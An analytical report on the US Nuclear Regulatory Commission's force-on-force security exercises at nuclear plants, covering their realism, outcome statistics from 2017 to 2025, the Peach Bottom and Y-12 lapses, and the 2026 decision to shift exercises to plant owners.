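Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) put the critics' case to a House subcommittee in 2006. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, she argued that real terrorists would have "speed, surprise and violence of action", and that the exercises tested none of these. She was most convincing about surprise. The exercises also lack violence, since a laser doesn't hurt the guard it hits or frighten the one beside him, but no exercise could include that. She went too far on speed, because one of the main things an exercise tests is whether the guards can reach their positions before the attackers finish. She also overstated GAO's evidence when she said that guards could tell "within minutes" when the attack would begin.

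### A gesture before the battle

Before every exercise, people walk around the site to check that the participants won't get hurt. On one of these walks, GAO's staff saw a plant employee make motions that may have revealed to the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position inside the protected area before the exercise began, which could have revealed their route. Many people also knew the scenarios, though they had signed forms promising not to share them.

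Brian pointed out that the plant knew GAO was watching when the employee gestured. That makes carelessness more likely than cheating, since a cheat would probably have passed on the target less publicly. Carelessness is still a concern, because such lapses were probably not rare if auditors noticed them at two of only three inspections.

GAO accepted that the safety walks and the early positioning were necessary. The NRC changed its procedures for the walks and told inspectors to look for signs that guards knew the plan. Checking several routes each time, including some that the attackers won't use, would be an easy further precaution.

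### What helps the attackers

The mock attackers know the plant unusually well, because their scenarios draw on everything the inspectors learned during planning week. Some of this advantage is realistic, since the design basis threat allows for well-informed attackers with inside help. But few insiders could explain the whole defence as well as the company does to the inspectors.

Simulated barriers can help either side. Nobody can blow up a plant's doors for a test, so somebody has to decide how long a breach would take. In the earlier example, the attackers needed 110 seconds to break through a door, and guards who were alerted as they started on it had 20 seconds to spare. If the exercise allows only 80 seconds for the same door, the guards arrive 10 seconds late, and the plant loses because of a 30-second error. An error in the other direction would let a plant win when it should have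 lost. Explosions cause a similar problem, because a real one would alert everybody nearby, while guards in an exercise may depend on a controller to tell them about it.

Time-outs are disruptive because the battles are short. Brian said a real attack would be expected to last three to eight minutes, so a five-minute safety pause could last as long as the fight. The pause also lets the attackers catch their breath and gives the guards time to think.

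Most of the regional NRC inspectors whom the Inspector General's office interviewed in 2009 called the exercises excessively adversarial, and blamed an aggressive mentality among the headquarters staff and the mock attackers. A few also thought the scenarios exaggerated the real threat. The headquarters staff who gave an opinion considered the exercises fair. They all had military or police experience, but most had inspected plants for less than two years, while the regional inspectors knew the regulations and the companies better.

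Aggression is realistic in people playing terrorists. Only the few inspectors who questioned the scenarios were saying that the exercises misrepresented a real attack, and the audit gives no examples.

The NRC also removed an unrealistic advantage for plants. From 2009, a company could count on an operator to save the reactor only if the operator had the necessary training and equipment and could physically do it during an attack. In the earlier example, using the valve wouldn't count if the operator had to reach it through a corridor that the attackers controlled.

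### Volunteers as referees

An exercise needs many controllers because one follows each participant. GAO found that the controllers' expertise varied from plant to plant. One plant used people with security backgrounds, while another used employees who had volunteered from other jobs.

At the plant with the volunteers, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises, despite cameras, armoured posts and rows of concrete blocks. They reached their targets in two of the exercises, but nobody could be sure whether the guards had already "killed" them. The NRC concluded that it couldn't validate the plant's defence, partly because of the controllers' training. Faulty laser equipment also contributed.

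Bad refereeing had made it impossible to say who won, but the plant's weaknesses were still visible. The NRC's inspectors stayed until the company had installed more security equipment, and the agency ordered another inspection. The company told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements in the six months between the two inspections. It raised ground-level guard posts, demolished buildings that could have hidden attackers, and put more guards and cameras inside. This time the NRC judged the plant's defense adequate. The laser gear worked better and revealed a new problem: several guards were shooting at attackers too far away to hit.

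GAO recommended that the NRC keep looking for ways to make the exercises more realistic. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, but it made some changes. At the first inspection, the NRC's team failed to tell the company about several problems that team members had raised. The agency corrected this after comments from GAO and its staff, and it gave better feedback at the next two inspections. By 2009 it also had a formal process for recording lessons from each inspection and using them to revise its guidance.

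The industry took on the training of controllers. NEI set up a workshop and wrote guidelines, which the NRC reviewed. The guidelines had reached their seventh revision by the time of the NRC's *Letter to Nuclear Energy Institute Inc* (2025). Better training makes controllers more competent, but those who work for the plant are no more independent of it.

### What the NRC could fix

Better equipment and referees could remove much of the confusion about who shot whom. Reliable lasers settle most disputes about hits, and recordings of everyone's positions could settle many of the rest. Safford recorded that in April 2026 the commissioners told their staff to use more technology when observing the plants' own exercises, and to sample the actions of guards, attackers and controllers. Professional referees from outside the plant would cost more, but they would be less likely to give away a target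 or favour colleagues.

Some improvements need no equipment. The NRC could choose the starting time at random from a longer window. Since two full shifts of guards have to be available anyway, it might also decide at the last minute which of them will fight, as long as there is time to hand out the gear.

Other departures from reality can't be eliminated. The plant has to know that an exercise is coming, guards with real weapons have to stand by, and the participants can't use live explosives and don't fear for their lives. A test of an AI laboratory's network can be more realistic because the testers can actually break in and copy a harmless file, so no referee has to estimate how long the defenses would have delayed them.

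### A cap on difficulty

In February 2026 the NRC staff told the commissioners, without asking for a vote, about two changes that would make the exercises simpler. One is a scoring system that limits how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine. It would follow the Energy Department's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix, adjusted for differences between the two agencies' design basis threats. The industry would draft the system, and the NRC staff would evaluate it before using it.

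In an invented example of such a cap, a plant has ten guards, and at least three of them must be free to defend the pumps. Each feature of the attack is worth points and keeps some guards busy elsewhere, and no scenario may total more than 8 points.

| Feature of the attack | Points | Guards kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle bomb | 4 | 3 |
| A team attacking from another direction | 3 | 3 |
| An insider who disables an alarm | 3 | 3 |

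Any two of these features score 6 or 7 points, so the inspectors may use them together. Two features keep six guards busy, which leaves four for the pumps, and the plant wins. All three would leave only one guard at the pumps, and the plant would lose, but they score 10 points, which is over the cap. The plant would therefore pass every exercise the inspectors could give it, although the public version of the design basis threat allows all three features in the same attack.

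The industry argues for a cap on complexity because an overloaded scenario tests the quality of the simulation more than the plant's security. Each added feature has to be simulated and requires more decisions by controllers, which creates more chances for error. NEI told the NRC in September 2025 that a grading system would "bound complexity, ensure realism, and promote consistency", according to the NRC background paper. A grading system could also reduce disputes over scenarios. These have been common enough for the NRC to create a formal appeals process, and in May 2025 NEI asked the agency to endorse a revised version of the industry's procedure for resolving them, according to an NRC letter. NRC staff say a cap would also let them focus on the features that intelligence suggests are most likely.

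These are good reasons to keep scenarios manageable, but a capped scenario no longer tests the whole threat. The staff acknowledged only that the change could create a "perception" of this, though in the example it would be true. Several capped exercises could cover every feature, but never all of them at once. The NRC will also stop running these exercises after 2028, and each plant will normally face only one more before then, so the inspectors could try only one of the three pairs.

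The staff also want scenarios that are "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The commissioners already make that judgement when they set the design basis threat. The cap would let the staff make it again, using a system the industry drafted. If a combination is too much for private guards, the commissioners could vote to remove it from the threat instead. Their April 2026 decision doesn't mention the cap.

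Scoring the difficulty of each scenario could make the exercises better if the NRC also set a minimum score. Companies can now help write their own scenarios, and NRC staff expect the quality to vary. A minimum would prevent very easy scenarios, and recording each score would show whether a plant had won against a hard attack or an easy one.

NEI planned to submit its proposal in February 2026, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice for a closed meeting on 22 April still described the submission as "planned", so it was apparently late.

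### Tactics that are hard to simulate

The other change ends live testing of certain tactics that the staff consider hard to simulate accurately and unfair to one side. Their public example is the use of narrow, unattended openings that cross a security boundary. They say an exercise can't reliably show whether such a tactic is a credible threat. The industry adds that testing these tactics has taken a lot of preparation and led to indeterminate results.

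The case for leaving out a tactic that nobody can imitate properly is stronger than the case for the cap. The law requires exercises to simulate the design basis threat only as far as practicable, and that exception fits such a tactic better than it fits a combination of three features that inspectors can already simulate one at a time.

A real attacker could still use a tactic that has been dropped from the exercises, and guards may practise less against it if they know they won't face it. The staff plan to use other security inspections to look for these weaknesses. That should work for checking whether a barrier is in place, which an inspector can see, but it won't show whether a guard would notice somebody getting past the barrier and arrive in time. The same staff paper also proposed cutting the hours for the whole security inspection programme by about half, which would leave the other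 inspections less time to look for these weaknesses.

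## What do the results show?

The guards defended the site effectively in 249 (91 per cent) of the 273 exercises the NRC judged between 2017 and 2025, and lost nine. The counts in the table come from the agency's annual reports to Congress and exclude cancelled exercises.

| Year | Inspections | Exercises judged | Effective | Marginal | Indeterminate | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
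| 2018 | 21 | 41 | 39 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 20 | 39 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 20 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 38 | 34 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 33 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 171 | 273 | 249 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

The count of zero ineffective exercises for 2020 is almost meaningless, because the NRC completed only one full inspection before the pandemic stopped the exercises in March. It later held limited drills at 16 plants, but these used as few guards as possible and left out the alarm stations and cameras, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the plant's defence would have worked. The agency's latest chart shows the same zero for 2020 as for 2024, when there were 38 exercises.

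The NRC reported 17 effective exercises for 2021, which can't be right because it held only 14 exercises that year, one at each of 12 plants and two at a fuel facility. The figure matches the number of inspections without a bad result if you include six limited drills that had no outcome. The table therefore counts 12 effective exercises.

Guards won some exercises only narrowly. According to the NRC, guards at three plants in 2017 stopped the attackers only at, or just outside, the location of a target set with a single element. The attackers would have won by destroying that element, so the agency called these results marginal. The marginal exercise in 2019 is harder to interpret because the NRC's only explanation was that the company had not trained and qualified all its controllers.

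Some of the ten indeterminate exercises may have been defeats for the guards. Four of the ten took place in 2024, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded no ineffective exercises. The Commission reported that one in 2018 resulted from a problem with controlling the guards' working hours. If all ten were counted as defeats, the loss rate would rise from 3.3 to 7 per cent.

Repeat inspections, by contrast, make the plants' results look better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted a re-inspection among the effective exercises of 2023, so at least one of that year's effective results came from a plant's second attempt.

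### Exercises and plants

Lyman writes that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. That figure and the 3.3 per cent in the table can both be right, because Lyman counts plants and the table counts exercises. A plant normally faces two exercises per inspection and fails if it loses either, so the failure rate for plants is up to twice the rate for exercises. The NRC carried out 147 inspections in these nine years, excluding the limited drills. If no site lost twice in one inspection, 9 of the 147 ended in failure, or 6 per cent.

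Lyman's range may come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which put ineffective exercises at "once or twice per 20 inspections", or 5 to 10 per cent, in its report for 2022. The rate in a single year can fall outside that range. It was zero in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2025, with two losses in 18 inspections.

His wording needs correcting because the 5 to 10 per cent applies only to the plants that the NRC inspected in a given year, about a third of the total. One or two failures a year amount to between 2 and 4 per cent of all plants.

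### How much can so few exercises show?

Two losses in 33 exercises is a rate of 6 per cent, but with numbers this small, luck could have affected the rate a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true loss rates that fit the result, runs from about 1 to 20 per cent. Pooling all nine years narrows it to about 1.5 to 6 per cent, assuming the exercises were equally hard throughout.

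Luck can also explain the change from no losses in 2024 to two in 2025. If the guards' true loss rate was 3.3 per cent in both years, they had a 28 per cent chance of losing none of the 38 exercises in 2024 and a 30 per cent chance of losing at least two of the 33 in 2025. A company or regulator that treated either year's result as a trend would be reading too much into it.

These figures are averages, and the exercises reveal much less about any one plant. Suppose a plant would lose one in five of the attacks that inspectors might plan. Its chance of winning each exercise is 0.8, so the chance that the inspection catches the weakness is:

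- with two exercises: 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36
- with one exercise: 1 − 0.8 = 0.20

One exercise at this plant would show no loss four times out of five, and two exercises would both show no loss nearly two times out of three. The inspectors would need 14 exercises for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss. That would take 21 years at two exercises every three years, or 42 years at one every three years.

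The calculation assumes that the exercises are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the other. Real exercises probably aren't independent, and the second may reveal less or more than calculated. If the same shift defends the plant in both, the plant will tend to win both or lose both, so the second exercise reveals less. If the two results always matched, two exercises would reveal no more than one. But inspectors can also aim the two attacks at different weak points, which gives them a better chance of finding a plant's one serious flaw.

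We also can't tell from the average how the weakness is spread across plants. A loss rate of 3.3 per cent could mean that every plant would lose one attack in 30, or that one plant in 15 would lose half of its attacks and the others would never lose. In the second case, a terrorist group of the expected strength could beat three or four of the roughly 54 plants half the time.

Checking whether the same plants lose repeatedly would show whether all plants are about equally good or some are much weaker. If all were equally good, hardly any would lose both exercises in one visit, whereas a plant that loses half its exercises would lose both in a quarter of its visits. The NRC has the records to check this, but outsiders can't because its public reports leave out which plants lost, and even whether the two losses in 2022, or the two in 2025, happened at the same plant.

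### Why do plants fail less often than in 1998?

The attackers beat 47 per cent of the plants under OSRE, compared with about 6 per cent now. Part of the fall may come from running fewer attacks per inspection. Each OSRE covered four target sets, and the attackers destroyed about 40 in total at the 57 plants. If they attacked each target set once, they won about 18 per cent of their attacks. A plant with an 18 per cent chance of losing each attack would fail today's two-exercise inspection roughly 30 per cent of the time. Halving the number of attacks could have cut the failure rate from 47 to about 30 per cent without any improvement in the guards, but it doesn't explain the further fall to 6 per cent.

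Better defence is surely part of the explanation. Even Lyman agrees that plants' security performance has improved significantly since OSRE. The improvement is more impressive because the NRC strengthened the mock attackers after September 11. Companies also make changes after exercises they won, according to the NRC's report for 2014. A company may add a fence because the attackers moved faster than it expected, or put cameras further out to detect them sooner. The NRC doesn't require these additions, but they become binding once the company writes them into its security plan.

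Guards may also have improved more at the exercises than at stopping terrorists. Much of what they learn from the industry's attack teams would help in a real attack, but they may also learn skills that help only in the exercise, such as guessing when the attack will start or recognising those teams' habits.

The guards lost 3 of 48 exercises in 2021 and 2022, after the long interruption during the pandemic, compared with 6 of 225 in the other years. They may have become rusty without practice, but with so few losses the difference could easily be chance.

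The tests may also have become easier. Nobody outside the programme can check, because the NRC doesn't publish how hard its scenarios are. If the NRC adopts the proposed cap on scenario difficulty, later results won't be comparable with earlier ones.

Inspectors reported fewer findings partly because they changed their method, which can look like better security. Force-on-force inspections produced 22 findings in 2014 and 26 in 2015, according to the NRC and RadWaste Monitor. They produced nine in 2017, three in 2019 and five in 2025, although the number of inspections fell only slightly. The NRC attributed the decline up to 2022 to companies' security programmes maturing and to its inspectors "increasingly taking a risk-informed approach", which means concentrating on the problems they consider most dangerous. Only the first of these changes is an improvement in security. The number of ineffective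 exercises stayed at about one or two a year, but these numbers are too small to rule out a modest improvement.

The same problem affects the NRC's other security inspections. Total findings fell by 48 per cent, from 123 in 2024 to 64 in 2025. The NRC attributes part of the drop to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment. But inspectors also checked less, which usually means they find less. In June 2025 the NRC told them to check only the minimum number of samples in each area unless a plant was performing badly, and a government shutdown that autumn reduced the number of inspections.

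Two experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. Each cell in the table gives the expected result if that explanation were the main one.

| Experiment | Better defence | Training to the test | Easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an attack from 2005, with the usual notice | Guards do better than in 2005 | Guards do better than in 2005 | Guards do no better than in 2005 |
| Run a current attack at an unexpected time, with unfamiliar attackers | Guards do as well as usual | Guards do worse than usual | Guards do as well as usual |

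Safety limits how much the NRC could surprise a plant, but the agency could tell only the few managers who need to know, and give them a window of several weeks instead of a date. Counting wins and losses would be too crude a measure, because reliably detecting a rise in the loss rate from 3 to 10 per cent would take about 200 surprise exercises and 200 announced ones, and the NRC runs fewer than 40 exercises a year. Measuring how long the guards take to notice the attackers and get into position would show a difference much sooner, because every exercise provides those times, whether the guards win or lose.

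### Asleep at Peach Bottom, hammering at Y-12

Exercises can also miss a weakness that disappears during them. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania secretly filmed his colleagues sleeping in the "ready room", where armed guards wait between patrols, ready to respond to an attack. The guards worked for Wackenhut, which also supplied the mock attackers.

A former Wackenhut manager had already written to the NRC in March 2007 that guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which reported finding no evidence. The agency did not send a special inspection team until September, after a New York television station obtained the videos. Exelon then ended Wackenhut's contract at the plant.

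A force-on-force exercise was unlikely to catch guards sleeping on duty, because guards who expect a mock attack stay awake. In a real attack, a sleeping response team could lose a minute or more to the attackers before it started to move, but the exercise would have measured the same team awake. The failure was more in the NRC's everyday supervision and its handling of complaints. But it also shows that a plant's result in an exercise is closer to its best performance than to its normal one.

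The break-in at Y-12, the Energy Department's uranium site, exposed a similar gap. The department had tested the site for years with mock attacks by opponents far more dangerous than the three peace activists who broke in on 28 July 2012. The activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers before a guard confronted them.

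The department's inspector general found that an important security camera had been broken for months and that guards had grown used to frequent false alarms. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. During an exercise, people in the alarm station have good reason to treat any alarm as the start of the attack, but on an ordinary night almost every alarm is false, and they learn to expect a deer or a gust of wind. Ordinary inspections can find a broken camera, but to learn how guards react to an alarm when they expect nothing, a regulator would need small unannounced tests, such as setting off a fence sensor at three in the morning and timing the response.

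The two cases show that a site can prepare for an attack by a large armed group and still fail to notice three people with bolt cutters. They don't prove that exercises are useless, and the activists at Y-12 never got inside the building.

### What the public may see

The NRC publishes how many exercises it held, how they ended and how many security problems inspectors found. It sometimes adds a sentence about what went wrong in an exercise. It withholds the names of the plants that lost, how the attackers won and what the companies changed. Those details go in a separate, restricted report to one Senate committee and one House committee. The policy dates from November 2004, when the commissioners ordered their staff to withhold specific information about security findings.

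The report for 2021 names the 12 plants that had a full exercise that year, including Turkey Point in Florida and Susquehanna in Pennsylvania. One of the 12 lost and another had an indeterminate result, but the NRC doesn't reveal which, so people who live near one of these plants can't tell from the report how it did.

The NRC has a good reason to keep recent losses secret, because a list of those plants would help terrorists choose a target. The name of a plant that lost five years ago should be of little use to an attacker, since the company has to fix the weakness. A description of how the mock attackers got in could stay dangerous for much longer, because a plant's layout rarely changes. The NRC could publish the old names without the descriptions.

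Secrecy also removes the fear of bad publicity, which was one reason companies prepared hard in the OSRE years. The NRC can still insist on repairs after a defeat, and the two committees can ask questions, but neighbours, investors and journalists can't tell a company that never loses from one that loses repeatedly.

The public also can't hold the NRC to account for the quality of its tests. If the agency made the exercises easier, the published failure rate would fall, which would look like progress. Publishing some statistics could expose this without identifying vulnerable plants, such as the number of plants that failed in two successive cycles, the average difficulty of the scenarios, or how many seconds the guards typically had to spare.

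The NRC may instead publish less. Congress still requires an annual report on the results, but once the agency drops the outcome labels, outsiders won't be able to extend the table at the start of this section unless the NRC replaces the labels with something equally clear.

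## Why is the NRC handing the exercises to plant owners?

For about a decade, plant owners had asked the NRC to let them run the exercises themselves. Their guards rarely lost, and by 2026 both Congress and the president were pressing the agency for leaner inspections. The NRC's staff wanted to keep two NRC-run exercises at each plant, but in April 2026 the commissioners overruled the staff and chose to phase out the NRC's exercises.

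### A trial of the plants' own exercises

Every plant already runs its own force-on-force exercise each year. In 2014, the NRC cut the number of exercises it ran from three per inspection to two, and its inspectors began observing the plants' exercises. By 2016, NEI had recommended that the NRC stop running exercises and evaluate the plants' own instead.

In their 2016 paper, the NRC staff warned the commissioners that the change might weaken the agency's ability to evaluate plants' defences and would need a legal review. An internal working group had just found that plants varied in how well they controlled their own exercises, how challenging they made them and how accurately they portrayed the attackers described in the design basis threat.

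That October the commissioners ordered a review of the whole security inspection programme, with instructions to look for efficiencies and avoid a fundamental redesign. The staff delivered it a year later as the NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program Assessment Results and Recommendations for Program* (2017), also known as SECY-17-0100. Marissa Bailey, who ran the agency's security operations division, described three options for each three-year cycle in *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2017):

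- The NRC keeps running two exercises, with a simpler planning process.
- The NRC runs one exercise. If the guards win, a second attack starts at or inside the boundary of the protected area, to test the inner defences.
- The NRC runs one exercise and inspects one of the plant's own, in which the company writes the scenario and its employees play the attackers.

The second option would have addressed GAO's complaint that the inner defences go untested when guards stop the mock attackers at the fence. The staff recommended the third, which would reduce planning time and remove a day on site. It was also a trial of whether plants could control conflicts of interest in their own exercises. Bailey said one benefit was that the NRC would get data on this, which would inform any later changes.

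The industry had offered little evidence that it was ready. At a public meeting in July 2017, Bailey asked its representatives to help her argue that good performance justified fewer NRC exercises, because all she had was "a statement in your letters", according to the transcript in the NRC's *Status of Security Baseline Inspection Program Assessment in Response to SRM-SECY-16-0073* (2017). Chris Kelley of Exelon replied that his company had had one ineffective exercise in his ten years there. A.J. Clore of NEI said that ineffective exercises were very rare and that the plants' own exercises were now as good as the NRC's. The low number of defeats supports the claim that guards usually beat the NRC's attackers, but it isn't evidence of the quality of the plants' own exercises. Clore's claim about those contradicted what the working group had found a year earlier.

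The commissioners told the staff in October 2018 to design the third option, received the design in May 2019 and approved it in May 2024. The trial began on 1 January 2026, at the start of a new three-year cycle.

### What the staff proposed in February 2026

About a month later, the staff asked the commissioners to replace it. By then President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reduce burdens on plants, and NEI had sent the agency three letters. In March 2025 NEI proposed that companies write the scenarios to the NRC's specifications. In July it asked the agency to stop running exercises at operating plants. In September it repeated that request and offered company-written scenarios as a fallback.

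The staff's paper of 3 February 2026, SECY-26-0015, adopted something close to the fallback. The NRC staff proposed four changes to the exercises:

- The NRC would run two exercises in one visit and stop making a separate visit to watch the plant's own.
- A company could choose to write the scenarios. The NRC would pick the target sets, the lines of attack and the features of the design basis threat to test, and would approve the finished plan.
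- Inspectors would no longer label an exercise effective or ineffective.
- Losing would no longer count as a violation in itself. The company would still have to correct the weaknesses, and inspectors would check some of the corrections during routine visits.

The staff wanted two exercises partly because an exercise sometimes produces no usable result. Ten of the 273 exercises between 2017 and 2025, or about one in 27, were indeterminate. With about 18 inspections a year and one exercise in each, the NRC would have to return to a plant roughly once every year and a half. With two exercises per inspection, both would be indeterminate only about once in 750 inspections, assuming a problem in one doesn't make a problem in the other more likely.

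The package would cut the annual hours for all security inspections at a plant from 287 to between 149 and 170, depending on who wrote the scenarios. The staff's table shows that force-on-force inspections would fall from 131 hours a year to between 48 and 69. Most of the other savings would come from merging eight inspection procedures into two. The Nuclear News article *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) mistakenly gives the totals for all security inspections as the hours for force-on-force inspections.

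The reported reduction of 41 to 48 per cent also overstates the cut, because the staff compared the normal hours under the old programme with the minimum under the new one. The old minimum was 216 hours, so the cut from minimum to minimum is between 21 and 31 per cent. For example, one of the two new procedures, the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), took effect on 1 July with a budget of 16 to 24 hours a year, and the staff included only 16 in their total.

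The NRC staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss violations in areas the agency considers lower-risk, and that some areas might go without regular inspection. They also said that checking cybersecurity every three years instead of every two could delay the discovery of problems just as plants install more digital equipment. They expected that company-written scenarios would probably vary in quality and lead to new disputes between the NRC and plant owners.

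The NRC staff conceded less about independence and accountability. They wrote that the changes might create a "perception" of less direct oversight, and that people might think companies were less accountable for fixing what went wrong. But the concern about oversight is more than a matter of perception, because companies would have a larger part in designing their own tests.

The industry liked the new scenario process and the end of pass-or-fail results. Some companies objected to the second NRC exercise as a step backwards because the commissioners had already agreed to only one. Others preferred two exercises in one visit to two separate visits.

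### What the commissioners decided

The commissioners approved most of the package in early April 2026, including company-written scenarios and the end of the labels, but rejected the second NRC exercise. In the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC will run one exercise at each plant, and inspectors will examine another that the plant runs. After that, Safford recorded, the NRC should move to "observing a single licensee-conducted exercise".

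| Period or proposal | Exercises the NRC runs per inspection | What the NRC does with the plant's own exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to about 2013 | Three | No set observation |
| About 2014 to 2025 | Two | Observes |
| Staff proposal, February 2026 | Two | Stops observing |
| 2026 to 2028, as decided | One | Inspects one in more depth |
| After 2028, as decided | None | Observes one |

Lyman correctly points out that the staff never offered the commissioners this option. The staff's background paper mentioned it only as something NEI wanted. The commissioners also decided three months into the trial meant to test whether plants could run a fair exercise.

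The trial's results can still affect how the handover works. By June 2028 the staff must give the commissioners a transition plan that draws on experience from both kinds of exercise. But the trial will probably not decide whether the handover happens, because the commissioners asked for the plan as an information paper, which normally needs no vote. They have also given up some control over later changes. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that the staff can now revise the agency's oversight of reactors by notifying the commissioners, unless a majority of them decides that a change raises a policy question.

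The NRC's public summary of the vote mentions only the companies' larger role in writing scenarios and omits the agency's plan to stop running exercises. The decision applies to power plants. The two fuel facilities that may hold bomb material have a separate inspection programme, and the staff have promised to pursue similar changes there "where appropriate".

### The case for the change

The handover would save little of the inspectors' time, though supporters can point to lower costs. NRC staff estimate that one NRC-run exercise now takes 112 to 176 inspector hours. Even if the NRC sent nobody to observe the exercises run by plant owners, it would save about 2,000 to 3,200 hours a year across roughly 54 plants, or one or two people's working time. That excludes travel, the laser gear and the military advisers. Companies may save more, because they could stop paying for the standing attack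 teams and the NRC will observe an exercise they have to hold anyway. But they may also need better laser gear of their own, and the commissioners told the staff to watch for such burdens.

The industry also argues that plants have earned lighter oversight. Their guards rarely lose, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that nuclear plants were "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities in the country", according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. But much of the evidence that plants are well protected comes from exercises the NRC ran. A good record in independent tests is a stronger reason to hold them less often than to replace them with tests the plants run themselves, which would end the independent record.

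Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that without the labels both sides would think more about what they could learn and less about whether "the good guys won". That seems plausible. A company that can't fail has less reason to fight for an easy scenario and more reason to try out a defence it isn't sure of, though it may also have less reason to prepare. But this is a reason to drop the labels, which the commissioners have also done for the NRC's own exercises, and not a reason to have plants run the exercises themselves.

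Groom's other argument was that companies "know their facilities better than we do", so their scenarios would be more realistic. He added that the NRC would still pick the target. That is true under the process the commissioners approved for the current cycle, but their decision doesn't settle who will pick it after 2028.

The staff had two models for giving companies a larger role, emergency drills and the Department of Energy's security tests. In an emergency drill, a company writes an accident scenario and the NRC evaluates the response. Mock attacks differ from these scripted accidents because their results depend on how hard the attackers try. At the Department of Energy, a team at each site writes a catalogue of scenarios, a federal security official approves them, and the department's assessors choose one to run. This uses the team's knowledge of the buildings without letting the site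 decide which attack it will face. The staff cautioned that the department's process doesn't fit the NRC's exactly because the department tests government facilities.

Finally, the agency was under orders to change. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the development of nuclear power, required the NRC to report to Congress on how it could improve its inspections. Trump's order, Executive Order 14300, applied to the agency's inspections as well as its security rules. These instructions help explain the timing, but they didn't force the commissioners to end NRC-run exercises. The staff believed they could carry out the order with two such exercises at every plant.

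### The case against it

The background paper that NRC staff gave the commissioners contains some of the best evidence against the handover. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standardised laser gear, and scenarios that the NRC develops itself. The staff state that the NRC uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise. They also report that NRC exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's written plans, and that guards still lose despite many earlier inspections.

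In the future exercises, the same company will employ the attackers and planners, and it will employ or hire the guards. Unless the NRC forbids it, some attackers may work at the plant they attack, as they did before 2001. Even Wackenhut couldn't let its attackers take part at plants where they worked. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared these exercises to professional wrestling. The comparison goes too far, because wrestlers agree on the winner beforehand, and NRC inspectors can object if an attack looks feeble.

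The results will also be harder to compare. For two decades plants have faced attackers trained to a common standard, but after 2028 each company may use its own team. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see "significant declines or adverse trends", but weaker attackers could hide a decline. In the earlier example of a race between guards and attackers, the guards had 60 seconds to spare. If the guards become 40 seconds slower and the company's attackers are 50 seconds slower than the old team, the margin grows to 70 seconds, and the plant appears to have improved even though its guards are slower.

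The NRC can measure the difference during the current cycle, because each plant's guards will face both an NRC-run exercise and one run by the plant. It won't learn much from wins and losses alone, because losses are rare. By June 2028 about 45 plants should have had their NRC-run exercise, and at the recent loss rate the guards would lose one or two of those. Even if the plants' own exercises were exactly as hard, the guards would have a 22 per cent chance of winning all 45. The NRC would learn more by comparing how quickly the attackers moved and how much time the guards had to spare in the two kinds of exercise.

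Critics add that the world is getting more dangerous. In April the Union of Concerned Scientists cited the conflict in the Middle East, and in September Lyman warned about drones with military capabilities and cyber attacks that use AI. The drones are mainly an argument for a tougher design basis threat, because even an NRC-run exercise wouldn't test a plant against an attack that the design basis threat leaves out. But a greater risk of attack makes it more dangerous to believe a test result that overstates a plant's security, whoever ran the test.

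Other inspections may not make up for the loss. The NRC is moving some routine security checks to its resident inspectors at the plants. Lyman says these inspectors are overwhelmed and lack specialised security training, though the NRC staff planned to give them limited training. He also reports that the agency has eliminated the security office whose staff wrote the February proposal. According to E&E News, the NRC's leaders call the wider reorganisation a "flattening" that makes the agency more efficient, but some employees and former officials have warned that it could compromise national security and the agency's independence.

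### Does observing an exercise satisfy the law?

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises. Taken literally, this wording requires the NRC to conduct the evaluation but allows somebody else to run the exercise. However, the NRC's claim to be conducting an evaluation would be weak if it neither chose the attack scenario nor decided whether the plant had passed.

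In 2017 Bailey stressed that watching a plant's own exercise under the third option would be "an inspection". In 2026 the commissioners used the same word for what the NRC will do during the current cycle, but "observing" for what it will do afterwards. If observers judge how well the guards performed and make the company fix what went wrong, the NRC can reasonably call that an evaluation. Observers can do this without the old labels, although the staff will have to change the format of the annual reports to Congress.

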